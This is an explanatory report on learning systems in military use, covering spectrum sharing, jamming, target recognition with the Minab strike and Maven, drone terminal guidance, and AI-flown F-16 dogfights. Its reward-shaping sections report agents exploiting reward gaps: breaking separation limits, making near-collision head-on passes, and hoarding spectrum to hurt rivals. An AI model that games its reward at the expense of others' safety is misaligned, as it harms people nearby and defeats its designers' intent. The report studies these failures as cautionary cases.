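DARPA's announcement credited GatorWings with using reinforcement learning to make the most of each pocket of spectrum. In the team's own accounts, learning had a much smaller role. Its radio could use 40 channels with 10 time slots in each, or 400 pockets, and any of about 90 pairs of radios might use each one. That makes roughly 90⁴⁰⁰ possible schedules, far too many to learn, so the team used learning only to decide how much of each rival's spectrum to use (Bowyer, Greene and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access*). Conventional optimisation chose the data streams and filled in the schedule.

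For each rival, the learned part took five inputs: its own team's score relative to the threshold, the rival's score relative to the threshold, whether the rival had the lowest score, how much spectrum the rival used, and how much of that spectrum the two teams shared. Rounding these inputs gave 80,000 states, with 20 actions in each. The match score was the reward. The team used SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but replaces the "max" term with the value of the action the program actually takes next. Past matches covered only some of the 1.6 million state-action combinations, so a small neural network estimated the values of the rest.

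The alternative was an expert system, a set of hand-written rules. For example, the system gave up channels if both rivals were well behind and below the threshold, and took many more if everyone was above the threshold and a rival reported a higher score.

Bowyer and colleagues compared the rules with the learned version in ten pairs of matches, each pair with the same opponents and scenario. The rules scored higher in four pairs, the learned version in one, and the other five were about equal. This is only weak evidence that the rules were better, because teams could start in different positions in the two matches of a pair, which changes the interference, but there is no sign that learning had an advantage. The learned version sometimes took too many channels, perhaps because aggressive play raised its average score across its training matches. It was better at discounting false reports.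 In one pair, both rivals falsely reported high scores, and the rules responded by taking more spectrum while the learned version held back, though both scored very poorly.

The team trained its selector on recorded matches beforehand, so it did not learn during a match. Shea, one of the team's leaders, says in the presentation *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (2020) that rivals changed their strategies rapidly in the last few weeks, the learned selector "couldn't catch up", and the team switched to its expert system. The prize for learned radio therefore seems to have gone to a design that chose channels by hand-written rules. Shea also complained of too little training data and recommended a cheaper simulator.

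Zylinium's radio also relied on rules and optimisation, despite the title of its report. The radio chose which data streams to carry by solving a knapsack problem, in which each stream has a value in points and takes up part of a limited capacity. A rule set how aggressively the network used spectrum. It expanded when the weakest team reported at least 75% of the threshold score and contracted when that team fell back. In one practice match, it expanded from about 7 to 17 of the 20 available megahertz. MarmotE similarly used all the spectrum it could when its rivals were above the threshold and used less when they were not.

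The winners later tried learning under easier conditions. In *A Deep Q-Learning Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Experiment*, Shea and Wong gave five teams the same radio and gave every team the lowest team's score, so nobody gained by harming a neighbour. A neural network took in 28 measurements every second and chose how many of 20 channels a team should use, while written rules still picked which ones. It outperformed an equal split of the channels by letting distant teams use the same frequencies. Learning can evidently find such opportunities, but here every team ran a known design and had the same goal.

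### From signal libraries to devised responses

A jammer traditionally works from a library. Analysts study recordings of a foreign radar, write down its frequencies and pulse patterns, and pair them with a response that should disrupt it. In flight, the jammer measures an incoming signal and looks up the match. A Northrop Grumman manager said in Avionics' *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* in 2018 that the vast majority of fielded systems for detecting such signals used lookup tables. Lookup is fast, and engineers can inspect every entry. But it works badly when an enemy can change a radar's waveform in software, because analysts may need far longer to describe the new signal than the enemy needed to create it.

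DARPA began looking for an alternative around 2010. Its Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare programme, or BLADE, was meant to counter unfamiliar communication networks in the field. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, which followed in 2012, was meant to help airborne jammers counter new or changing radars. In both programmes, the system was to describe a signal from its behaviour, devise a response, and judge from later signals whether the response had worked.

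That last step is harder for a jammer than for a radio. A radio receives acknowledgements, but a jammer gets no confirmation from the enemy radar and has to infer success from the radar signals it receives. A radar that stops tracking and returns to searching may have lost its target, handed it to another radar, or changed mode for an unrelated reason. If the jammer counts all of these as success, it will learn to repeat a response that never worked.

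Training data are also scarce. A BAE Systems manager said in the same article that driverless-car developers can collect almost limitless data, but "there is not a giant repository of data on unknown radars". Recordings are often weak, old and unlabelled. Simulation helps only as far as its designers can guess how an unknown radar will behave.

None of this shows what armed forces use. According to the US Navy, the Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band, which EA-18G Growler aircraft carry in pods, has digital, software-based electronics and electronically steered antennas. These let it direct beams quickly and accept new jamming techniques as software. Neither ability requires a model that learns in flight. A separate effort, Reactive Electronic Attack Measures, aimed to add learning to the Growler, and Avionics reported that it was due to reach the fleet around 2025. Neither that target date nor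 a press report that calls a jammer "cognitive" is evidence that the software arrived. Settling the question would require an official document that specifies which parameters change during a mission and what data change them.

India's 2026 project for a jammer against cognitive radios is at an earlier stage. The Tribune's *DRDO develops jammer to counter AI-enabled ‘smart’ radios* reports that India's defence research organisation is still seeking companies to help design and build it. The organisation requires a vehicle-mounted system that covers 30 to 6,000 megahertz, reaches 20 kilometres and handles radios that change frequency 2,000 times a second.

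At 2,000 hops a second, a radio spends half a millisecond on each frequency. Its signal takes about 67 microseconds to reach a jammer 20 kilometres away, and the jamming signal takes about as long to reach a receiver at the same distance. The system must jam for most of the remaining 370 microseconds or so, which leaves very little time to find the new frequency and decide whether to attack it.

### When the opponent adapts too

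The proof that Q-learning reaches the right values assumes, among other things, that the probabilities of each result from an action in a given state stay the same. This is roughly true of weather and terrain over a short period, but not of an adapting opponent, whose behaviour depends on what the radio has been doing.

Suppose a radio has two channels and a jammer always attacks the one the radio used last. A radio that includes its last channel in its state will learn to alternate, and for a while every packet gets through. But if the jammer also learns, it will discover the alternation and attack the other channel, so every packet fails. The radio's value estimates, which were accurate when it learned them, are now wrong. The radio then learns to stay on one channel, the jammer learns to attack that channel, and the cycle repeats. The side that learns faster may gain an advantage, but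 neither finds a setting that remains best.

A radio can escape the cycle by choosing its channel unpredictably. Suppose there are two channels, and the radio chooses channel 1 with probability p while the jammer attacks channel 1 with probability q. The chance of success is then p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. At p = ½ this equals ½ whatever the jammer does. At p = 0.8, a jammer that detects the preference can always attack channel 1, and success falls to 20%. With 40 channels and a jammer that can block 10 of them, random choice gets about 75% of packets through. A sensible design might therefore use learning to discard channels that are bad for everyone, such as those with interference from a nearby television mast, and hop randomly among the rest.

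The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge was easier than a battlefield in this respect. Rivals could change their code between events, but they had to report their frequencies, and scores below the threshold, over the shared channel. Even with this information, the winners' learned selector fell behind. An enemy jammer will report nothing, and it can behave one way while the radio is learning and another way when the fighting starts.

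### Harm to friendly users of the spectrum

A radio that chooses settings that work well for its own users can still disrupt other radios nearby. If two friendly networks detect jamming and find the same clear channel, they may move to it at the same moment, interfere with each other, and then leave at the same time. Each may instead raise its power to overcome the other's interference. If both double their power, the ratio of wanted signal to interference stays the same, and the enemy can locate both networks more easily.

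Zylinium had a milder version of this problem in the first year. Each of its radios picked clear channels by sensing alone, and together they scattered transmissions over the whole band, leaving few gaps that another team could use. The team later had one radio draw up a shared list of allowed channels and take account of other teams' requests. The same amount of traffic then left wide, steady gaps, and collective scores were much higher than with sensing alone.

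Radios cannot detect users that only listen. A satellite ground station may be receiving a faint signal on a channel that seems empty to every radio nearby. Several networks may also each stay below the interference limit while their combined interference exceeds it. In the competition, the protected receiver reported how much interference reached it, and Zylinium's network went almost silent when the total was too high. Real receivers rarely broadcast such reports, and a military receiver could reveal its position by doing so.

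Zylinium also learned to transmit in the gaps between a radar's transmissions. It found the period of the interference reports and marked which tenths of a second were safe. Five copies of its network, running together, passed the hardest radar scenario. The method assumed that the radar repeated its schedule, which was occasionally untrue, and that one exact value in the reports meant the radar was off. The second assumption held throughout the contest, but it depended on how this radar reported, and another radar might not send reports at all.

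Part of the problem is that a reward based only on a network's own deliveries leaves out its neighbours' losses. The challenge tied each team's score to the weakest team's, and behaviour changed as soon as the last round loosened that tie. GatorWings' "Competition Mode" hoarded spectrum to keep it from other strong teams, and the hand-written ranking in the winners' later experiment still included channels used by higher-scoring neighbours, partly to interfere with them. Commanders can ask for a reward that penalises a radio for harming others, and engineers can add a separate rule checker that blocks forbidden frequencies or power levels. Both require someone to know which friendly users are nearby. IEEE Spectrum quotes a US communications regulator who doubted that rival companies would want to disclose such information. Military units have an even stronger reason to withhold it, because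 an enemy could use a list of who is transmitting where to choose targets.

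## Finding and identifying targets

Automatic target recognition uses software to find and identify objects of military interest in data from sensors such as daylight cameras, thermal cameras and radar. Many recent systems use convolutional networks like those that classify radio signals, except that the filters slide across a picture in two directions instead of along a row of samples. Armed forces display the results to staff who plan strikes, and use them on board drones that have to steer themselves after losing their radio link.

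### From sensor to output

The number of pixels an object spans is the first limit on what a recogniser can tell about it. Rearranging the Swedish drone's distance formula gives fW/d pixels for an object of size W at distance d, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army researcher, measured how much detail human observers needed to succeed half the time. Converted to pixels across the target's smaller dimension, his results are about 2 for detecting that something is there, 8 for recognising a class such as "tank", and 13 for identifying the type of tank. For a vehicle 2.3 metres high and a focal length of 1,500 pixels, the corresponding distances are roughly 1,700, 430 and 270 metres. Trained models don't have exactly the same limits as people, but they also lose detail with distance.

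The network searches the whole image and proposes many boxes, often several around the same vehicle. To remove duplicates, the software compares each pair of boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 pixels and cover 120, which gives 0.67. If the limit is 0.5, the software keeps only the box with the higher score. The same step can delete the box around a real target when two vehicles are parked close together.

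For each remaining box, the network gives a score to every class on its list. Many detectors multiply the score for whether the box contains an object by the score for the best class, so 0.9 and 0.8 produce a confidence score of 0.72. The class describes only what the object looks like, so the label "truck" doesn't show who is driving or whether the truck carries ammunition or flour.

Tracking links the boxes from one image to the next, so that the system follows one truck instead of reporting thirty a second. The tracker predicts where the truck should appear, looks for a box nearby, and combines the two:

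new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K depends on how reliable the prediction is relative to the measurement. If their variances are P and R, respectively, K = P/(P + R). Suppose the tracker predicts that the truck will be at pixel 400, with a standard deviation of 6, and the detector finds it at 410, with a standard deviation of 3. K is then 36/45, or 0.8, and the new estimate is 408. When the truck drives behind a barn, the tracker has only its predictions, which get less certain with every image. If a different truck comes out the other side, the tracker may attach the old track to it.

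### Moving the threshold

A recogniser produces far more boxes than its users need, so its designers or users set a threshold and discard every box that scores below it. Two measures describe the result. Precision is the share of reported targets that are real, TP/(TP + FP), where TP is the number of true detections and FP the number of false ones. Recall is the share of real targets that the system reports, TP/(TP + FN), where FN is the number it missed.

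The table uses invented but typical figures for a test with 100 real missile launchers.

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False targets | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 190 | 33% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 88 | 12 | 59 | 60% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 25 | 19 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 3 | 94% | 50% |

Depending on its threshold, this recogniser can find 95% of launchers or be correct in 94% of its detections, but not both at once. As with radio alarms, precision also falls where harmless objects are more common, while recall stays the same.

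The right threshold depends on how the detection will be used. If an analyst checks every detection, a false target wastes a minute of work while a missed launcher may lead to deaths, so a low threshold makes sense. If the detection steers a weapon, a false target could mean hitting a family car. Suppose a false target is C times as harmful as a missed one. Acting on a detection is then worthwhile only when its probability of being correct exceeds C/(C + 1), which is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful and 90% if a false target is nine times as harmful. Applying this rule requires the actual probability that the detection is correct, which a confidence score usually doesn't give.

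### Why a confidence score is not a probability

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Among detections that score 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. Training doesn't guarantee this. A common loss for a training example is −ln p, where p is the score the network gives to the right answer. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. So training keeps pushing the network's scores towards 1 even after it labels every training example correctly, although its accuracy on new images may not improve.

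To check calibration, testers group detections on held-back images by score and count how many in each group are correct. If 140 of 200 detections with scores near 0.9 are correct, the score overstates the probability by about 20 points. Temperature scaling, a simple way to reduce this error, divides the network's raw scores by a fixed number T before the softmax step. With T set to 2, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 74% instead of 94%. Testers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit the held-back images. Scaling doesn't change which class ranks first, so the network still makes the same classification errors.

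The correction holds only in conditions like those in the held-back images. Suppose testers calibrate a recogniser on images in which half the vehicles are military. A score of 0.8 then means an 80% chance that a vehicle is military. In a town where only one vehicle in twenty is military, the same score means a chance of about 17%, even if the vehicles look the same as they did in the test. Snow or camouflage can distort the scores further.

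### Maven and the people who use it

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Trained models were to mark vehicles, people and other objects so that analysts could look at the relevant footage. The Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, has a much wider role. It combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and presents them to planners and commanders, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that US forces were using it to generate and prioritise targets in the war with Iran.

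People still make several decisions in this process. A proposed target goes to intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". However, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine anticipates systems that initiate actions while people monitor them.

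Even if the official's statement is true, the software can still have a large influence. If Maven ranks 1,000 possible targets and staff have time to examine only 300 properly, the ranking determines which 300 they examine. Combining sources can also make a target seem better supported than it is. If a map, a target list and a planning file all copied "military compound" from one database, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the original entry. Precision and recall for the image recogniser wouldn't reveal this error, because it comes from combining the sources.

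### What investigators have established about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children, though published counts differ. Two US officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that US military investigators had concluded in preliminary findings that the United States carried out the strike.

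No published official finding ties the strike to AI-assisted targeting. The Pentagon has not released its full report, and in mid-October 2026 an official said the investigation was still under way, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Everything publicly known about AI in the case comes from unnamed officials, who told Bloomberg that investigators had found three contributing factors: flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. According to the summary of their account in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

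Even if the officials are right, their account does not show that AI chose the school. The building stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. None of the human reviewers caught the error. They had only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets. A single team working through 1,000 targets one at a time over five 12-hour days would have 3.6 minutes for each.

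Other reporting points to decisions by commanders. CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior officers bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the officers did this for "expediency". If the report is correct, the information needed to question the target was available without any AI.

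A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces hit the school and that the attack was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, without adequately verifying it or confirming that the building was a military objective. The article, a Reuters report, does not mention AI. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the investigators also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a missile aimed at the neighbouring compound that missed. The US State Department rejected the mission's report.

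Software could help catch an error like this one. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public sources such as Google Maps might flag anomalies for a person to review. Satellite images of the school had shown a playground and separate entrances for years. According to a Bloomberg source, Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. How well they work would depend on their recall. A tool that caught 90% of outdated entries would still pass one in ten, and those entries would look more reliable because they had been checked.

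### The network of AI agents

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. An agent here is a large AI model connected to memory, software tools and a program that lets it work towards a goal step by step. The Pentagon intends the network to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". His office, which also supports the Maven Smart System, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to the military news site Soldier Systems.

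An image recogniser takes a picture and draws boxes around the objects it detects, whereas an agent chooses which databases to query. Because the agent uses the results of each query to choose the next, errors can build up. If each of ten steps were independently right 98% of the time and any error spoiled the final option, that option would be sound only about 82% of the time. The agent may also reach the same conclusion by different routes on different days, or different conclusions from the same data.

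The Pentagon has committed to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" of the network. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing methods could support this commitment. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, such as that behaviour is repeatable and that the system's connections to other systems are fixed. Agents weaken all eight assumptions. For instance, an agent that stores what it has learned changes after testing, much as a model under field adaptation does, even if nobody has announced an update.

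The researchers did not test the Agent Network itself, so their review shows a gap in the methods, not a fault in the product. They think testers could still support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission or cannot break a rule enforced by separate software. Measuring the quality of an agent's options is harder. A commander can judge the three options on the screen, but measuring recall requires people to repeat the search independently to find good options the agent left out.

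### Holding a lock after the link fails

A recogniser on a small drone has a more limited job. In Ukraine, pilots steer many attack drones by live video, but the link often fails near the target, where jamming may be strongest and hills or trees block the signal as the drone descends. Terminal guidance lets the drone fly the last stretch alone. The pilot places a box around a vehicle on the screen and confirms the choice. The onboard computer stores the vehicle's appearance, searches each new image for the best match, and steers towards it.

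The drone steers by the angle to the target. If the target is x pixels from the centre of the image, its direction differs from the camera's by arctan(x/f), so an offset of 60 pixels with an f of 600 means about 6°. Turning straight towards the target works if it is parked, but leaves the drone chasing a moving vehicle from behind. Proportional navigation works better. It turns the drone at several times the rate at which the direction to the target is changing. Once that direction stops changing, the drone and the vehicle are on course to meet.

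A drone flying at 25 metres a second that loses its link 500 metres from a target vehicle needs 20 seconds to reach it. At 30 images a second, the software has to find the vehicle in 600 consecutive images or recover whenever it fails. The vehicle also grows in the image as the drone approaches, so the software's stored picture of it soon goes out of date. The software may lose the vehicle if it updates this picture too rarely, but if it updates after every image, small errors add up and it can start tracking the hedge beside the vehicle instead.

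This kind of lock doesn't need a model trained to recognise vehicles, since a simple matching program can follow any patch of pixels. A trained recogniser helps when smoke or trees hide the target, because it can search for a vehicle of the same class once the view clears. But if two similar trucks are on the road, it may find the wrong one.

### Who chose the target

News reports often use "autonomous" both for a drone that follows a target its pilot chose and for one that finds its own. Under US policy, a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even if nobody can control it after launch, while an autonomous weapon system selects the target itself. Both kinds of drone may carry the same camera, computer and recognition software.

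The consequences of a classification error depend on how the target was chosen, though. If a pilot has picked out a vehicle, an error mainly affects whether the drone hits it, but if the drone is searching alone, an error determines what it attacks. Reacquiring a lost target falls in between, because the pilot chose a particular truck but the software may have switched to another. Placing a reported system among these cases requires knowing whether a person picked out the individual object, when the link ended, and whether the software could switch targets afterwards. The Russian V2U drones in which Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control could not have received a pilot's choice in flight. The Swedish demonstration drone ranked and chose its own target, with a pilot standing by.

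### Reading the hit rates

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation in the final stage raised Ukrainian drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. This is the best-known figure for the benefit of these systems, but it is an estimate of performance in the field, not the result of a controlled trial. It also describes the drones and jammers of early 2025, so it can't replace a measurement of those in use in 2026.

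A large improvement is plausible, because a drone that would otherwise crash when its video fails may still hit its target. The size of the improvement depends on whether one counts hits per lock or per launch. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 fail or get lost before the pilot can lock on to anything, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The hit rate is 75% per lock but 45% per launch. A commander planning how many drones to bring needs the per-launch rate, but a manufacturer can quote the per-lock rate.

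Small trials add further uncertainty. Fifteen hits in 20 attempts is also a 75% hit rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. Crews may also save the more expensive guided drones for clear weather or stationary targets, which would raise their hit rate even if the software had no effect. A fair comparison would assign guided and unguided drones at random to similar missions and count every launch. Even then, the hit rate would show only how often drones struck the objects they were following, not whether those objects were legitimate targets.

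## Flying and manoeuvring under learned control

A drone that follows a locked target usually steers by a formula that engineers wrote, such as proportional navigation. A learned controller replaces the formula with a policy trained to turn measurements of the aircraft and its surroundings into control movements. The fullest public record of such controllers comes from the United States, where DARPA and the Air Force tested them first in simulated dogfights and later in modified F-16 fighters.

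### Training a policy in a simulator

A policy trained by reinforcement learning starts out flying badly, so developers do nearly all the training in simulators. One example is Lockheed Martin's entry in a 2020 dogfighting contest. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent, the program that flew the aircraft, which chose an action 50 times per simulated second. It based each choice on the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, its own fuel and its opponent's remaining health. Each action consisted of four numbers, for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. These went to the simulated F-16's flight control system, which still moved the control surfaces, so the policy replaced only the pilot's hands and feet.

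The simulator scored hits by geometry instead of modelling bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its nose pointed within about 1° of an opponent 500 to 3,000 feet away. The damage rate fell linearly with distance, from 1 unit of health a second at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost the fight if its health ran out or it flew below 1,000 feet.

An untrained agent almost never points its nose that precisely, so this score alone would give it very little to learn from. Lockheed's team therefore used reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for useful steps such as getting behind the opponent. The agent also began with easy scripted opponents and met harder ones, including earlier versions of itself, once it was winning more than half its fights. The team trained three policies this way. One manoeuvred to get behind the opponent, and two shot from any angle. A fourth policy then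 learned to choose among them ten times a second.

One of Lockheed's training runs covered tens of thousands of fights, but later figures are much larger. *Autonomy for the World*, by the US company Shield AI, reports that the company's agents fly millions of simulated dogfights a day, and a Lockheed press release quoted in The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) claims billions of simulated missions for a project in 2025. More trials help only with situations that the simulator can produce.

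### High scores from dangerous flying

Training raises whatever the reward measures. Suppose a designer takes the contest's damage score and subtracts a penalty of c for every second the agent spends within 1,000 feet of its opponent. With the opponent in its sights, the agent then earns this reward each second:

(3000 − d)/2500 − c if d is below 1,000, and (3000 − d)/2500 otherwise

A policy that stays at 1,000 feet earns a reward of 0.8 per second, while one that closes to 500 feet earns 1 − c. If c is 0.1, the second policy earns 0.9, so training favours it. That policy will break the separation rule in every fight, though it will probably win more of them.

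Raising c to 0.5 fixes this case but not others. An agent might cut inside the limit for two seconds, taking a penalty of 1, to gain five more seconds of shooting worth 0.8 each, or 4 in total. Rare violations are even harder to train away. A penalty of 50 for something that happens in one fight in 1,000 lowers the average score by only 0.05, which a designer could easily miss. But a very large penalty can backfire, because an agent early in training breaks the limit mostly by accident and may learn to avoid its opponent altogether. Designers therefore often add a separate program that overrides the policy near a limit.

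Lockheed's published rewards had a gap of this kind. Only the policy that manoeuvred for position had a penalty for getting too close, and it applied only when the agent was behind its opponent and within about 800 feet. The two shooting policies' reward for shooting faded below about 1,000 feet, which reduced the incentive to close in, but a head-on pass at 100 feet carried no separation penalty. That was reasonable for winning the contest but would have been unacceptable in a real aircraft. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the organisers' account, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn that reward shaping tends to encourage behaviour that designers did not intend.

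Pilots who watched Shield AI's early tests on a modified F-16 found a similar fault in flight. The agent closed too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

### The 2020 contest

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to find out whether pilots could come to trust combat autonomy, using dogfighting as the test problem. The programme started with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a low-cost test of whether the idea could work at all. Eight teams competed in simulation from November 2019, and the final was held on 18–20 August 2020. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then beat a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign Banger,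 5–0.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the opponents were equal, a given side would win 5–0 about once in 32 attempts, and Lockheed's runner-up also beat a graduate of the course 5–0. The conditions explain more. The agents received the exact position, speed and attitude of the other aircraft at every moment, without sensor noise, while the pilot had to get the same information through a virtual reality headset. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which also entered the contest, notes that fighter pilots don't normally train that way.

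Heron's agent won mostly with head-on gun attacks, which GTRI describes as difficult and unusual for pilots. Two aircraft closing at a combined 800 knots go from 3,000 to 500 feet apart in less than two seconds. An agent with perfect information that makes 50 corrections a second has a large advantage during that time. It then has about a third of a second to avoid a collision. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), developers had not yet trained the 2020 agents to follow combat training rules or stay within the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

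Banger lasted longer in the fifth fight, when he manoeuvred aggressively out of the agent's plane of attack. Five fights are too few to tell whether he would have found a way to beat the agent given more. The contest showed that reinforcement learning could produce precise, effective manoeuvres in a good simulator, but it did not test what an agent would do with a noisy radar, a wingman to protect or a rule against near misses. In February 2021, DARPA ran simulated fights of two aircraft against one. AIAA's *DARPA Tests AI Dogfighting in Two-Versus-One Simulations* (2021) describes them as a way to assess how agents handled restrictions on when they could fire.

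### The X-62A

The programme planned to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that it skipped the drones and went straight to the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Software from four developers flew the aircraft in early December 2022. In a video released with the programme's results, Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said this was the first time machine learning agents had controlled a fighter's flight path (DefenseScoop, 2024).

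The X-62A made 21 test flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The crew carried several agents and switched between them, and engineers sometimes uploaded new software while the jet was in the air. The flights therefore provide much stronger evidence about the development process than about any single version of an agent.

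In September 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks flying against a human-piloted F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres to build confidence in its safety, then moved on to attacks and nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, which Kohler doesn't specify, they were about 1.1 seconds apart.

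DARPA and the Air Force declined to say who won. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely. The flights continued in 2024, and Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat on 2 May, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*.

### Safety pilots and training rules

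Two pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit and could disengage the agent at any time. Defense News reports that they never had to take over. In the official account, Kohler says only that they did not use the safety switch during the dogfights, which does not rule out its use on earlier flights. The aircraft also has a safety trip system that can disengage experimental software automatically, but neither Defense News nor Kohler reports whether it ever did.

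Shield AI gives the most detail about the rules. Pilots had to call off an engagement if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. An agent also had to meet performance standards before it flew, including kills in more than 90% of the fights it began with an advantage and losses in fewer than 10% of those it began at a disadvantage. The company calls "near-zero safety violations" a top priority but doesn't report how many occurred. Kohler and Defense News don't report the number of violations or engagements, so readers can't calculate a violation rate.

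The reported minimum separation of 2,000 feet is twice Shield AI's limit, which suggests that the agents kept the required distance in the passes described. It doesn't show whether they followed other rules. A pilot takes over when a situation looks dangerous, but an agent can break a training rule, such as one about the angle of an attack, without looking dangerous.

### Small differences that grow

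A policy that performs well in a simulator may perform worse in an aircraft, and Lockheed's team found that even a tiny numerical difference can affect results. When the team moved a trained agent to a computer with a different kind of graphics processor, the same network given the same inputs produced outputs that differed by about 0.000001. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently. Although the simulated aircraft had not changed, some wins became losses and vice versa.

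This happens because each action alters the next observation, which alters the next action. A five-minute fight contains 15,000 such steps. If a difference grew by 0.1% at each step, it would be more than three million times larger by the end. In response, the team cut observations to six decimal places and actions to two during training, so that most tiny differences disappeared.

Rounding can't remove the larger differences between a simulated aircraft and a real one, such as gusts, worn parts, and delays in sensors and engines. Radio classifiers trained on simulated signals lost much of their accuracy on real recordings, and a controller's errors also affect what it encounters next. The public accounts of the X-62A contain no measurement of such a loss. Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence progresses from simulation dogfighting F-16s to real flight* reports that Hefron acknowledged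 some differences between simulated and live results, and Shield AI concedes that they do not match one-to-one. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory called it "critical" to fly the agents for this reason, and said the team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours.

### Training on many simulators at once

Domain randomisation is one way to prepare for an imperfect simulator. Each trial uses slightly different settings, such as a heavier aircraft or a slower response to the controls, and training raises the average reward across all of them. If the real aircraft falls within that range, the policy should cope with it. But a policy that has to suit many aircraft may not fly any one of them as well as possible.

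Aerospace America describes Have Remy, a US Air Force project that tested this approach in 2025. Lockheed built dozens of agents to evade missiles and trained them in simplified, randomised simulations. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five flew on the X-62A during about six flights that autumn. The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". They took back control when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

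The missile existed only in software, so the flights tested whether the agents could handle a real aircraft, not whether they could find a real missile. Participants said the skills transferred, and Lockheed reports that the project also tested algorithms for monitoring how closely an agent's flying matched its simulated performance. Neither The Aviationist nor Aerospace America gives a figure for the match.

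Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar to the pilots, but in one, an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. This was a good solution if the reward counted only escaping the missile. It might even suit an uncrewed aircraft if the airframe and engine can tolerate it, but a wingman who expects a normal left turn could be out of position.

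### A contrast on the ground

DARPA's RACER programme, which developed uncrewed vehicles to drive fast off road, divided the work differently. Its teams generally used trained models to judge the terrain from camera and laser measurements, for instance to tell tall grass, which a vehicle can drive through, from a rock of the same height. A conventional planner then scored many possible paths and chose the one with the best estimated score. An engineer who disagrees with a route can inspect the score of each option, which isn't possible with a policy that outputs stick movements.

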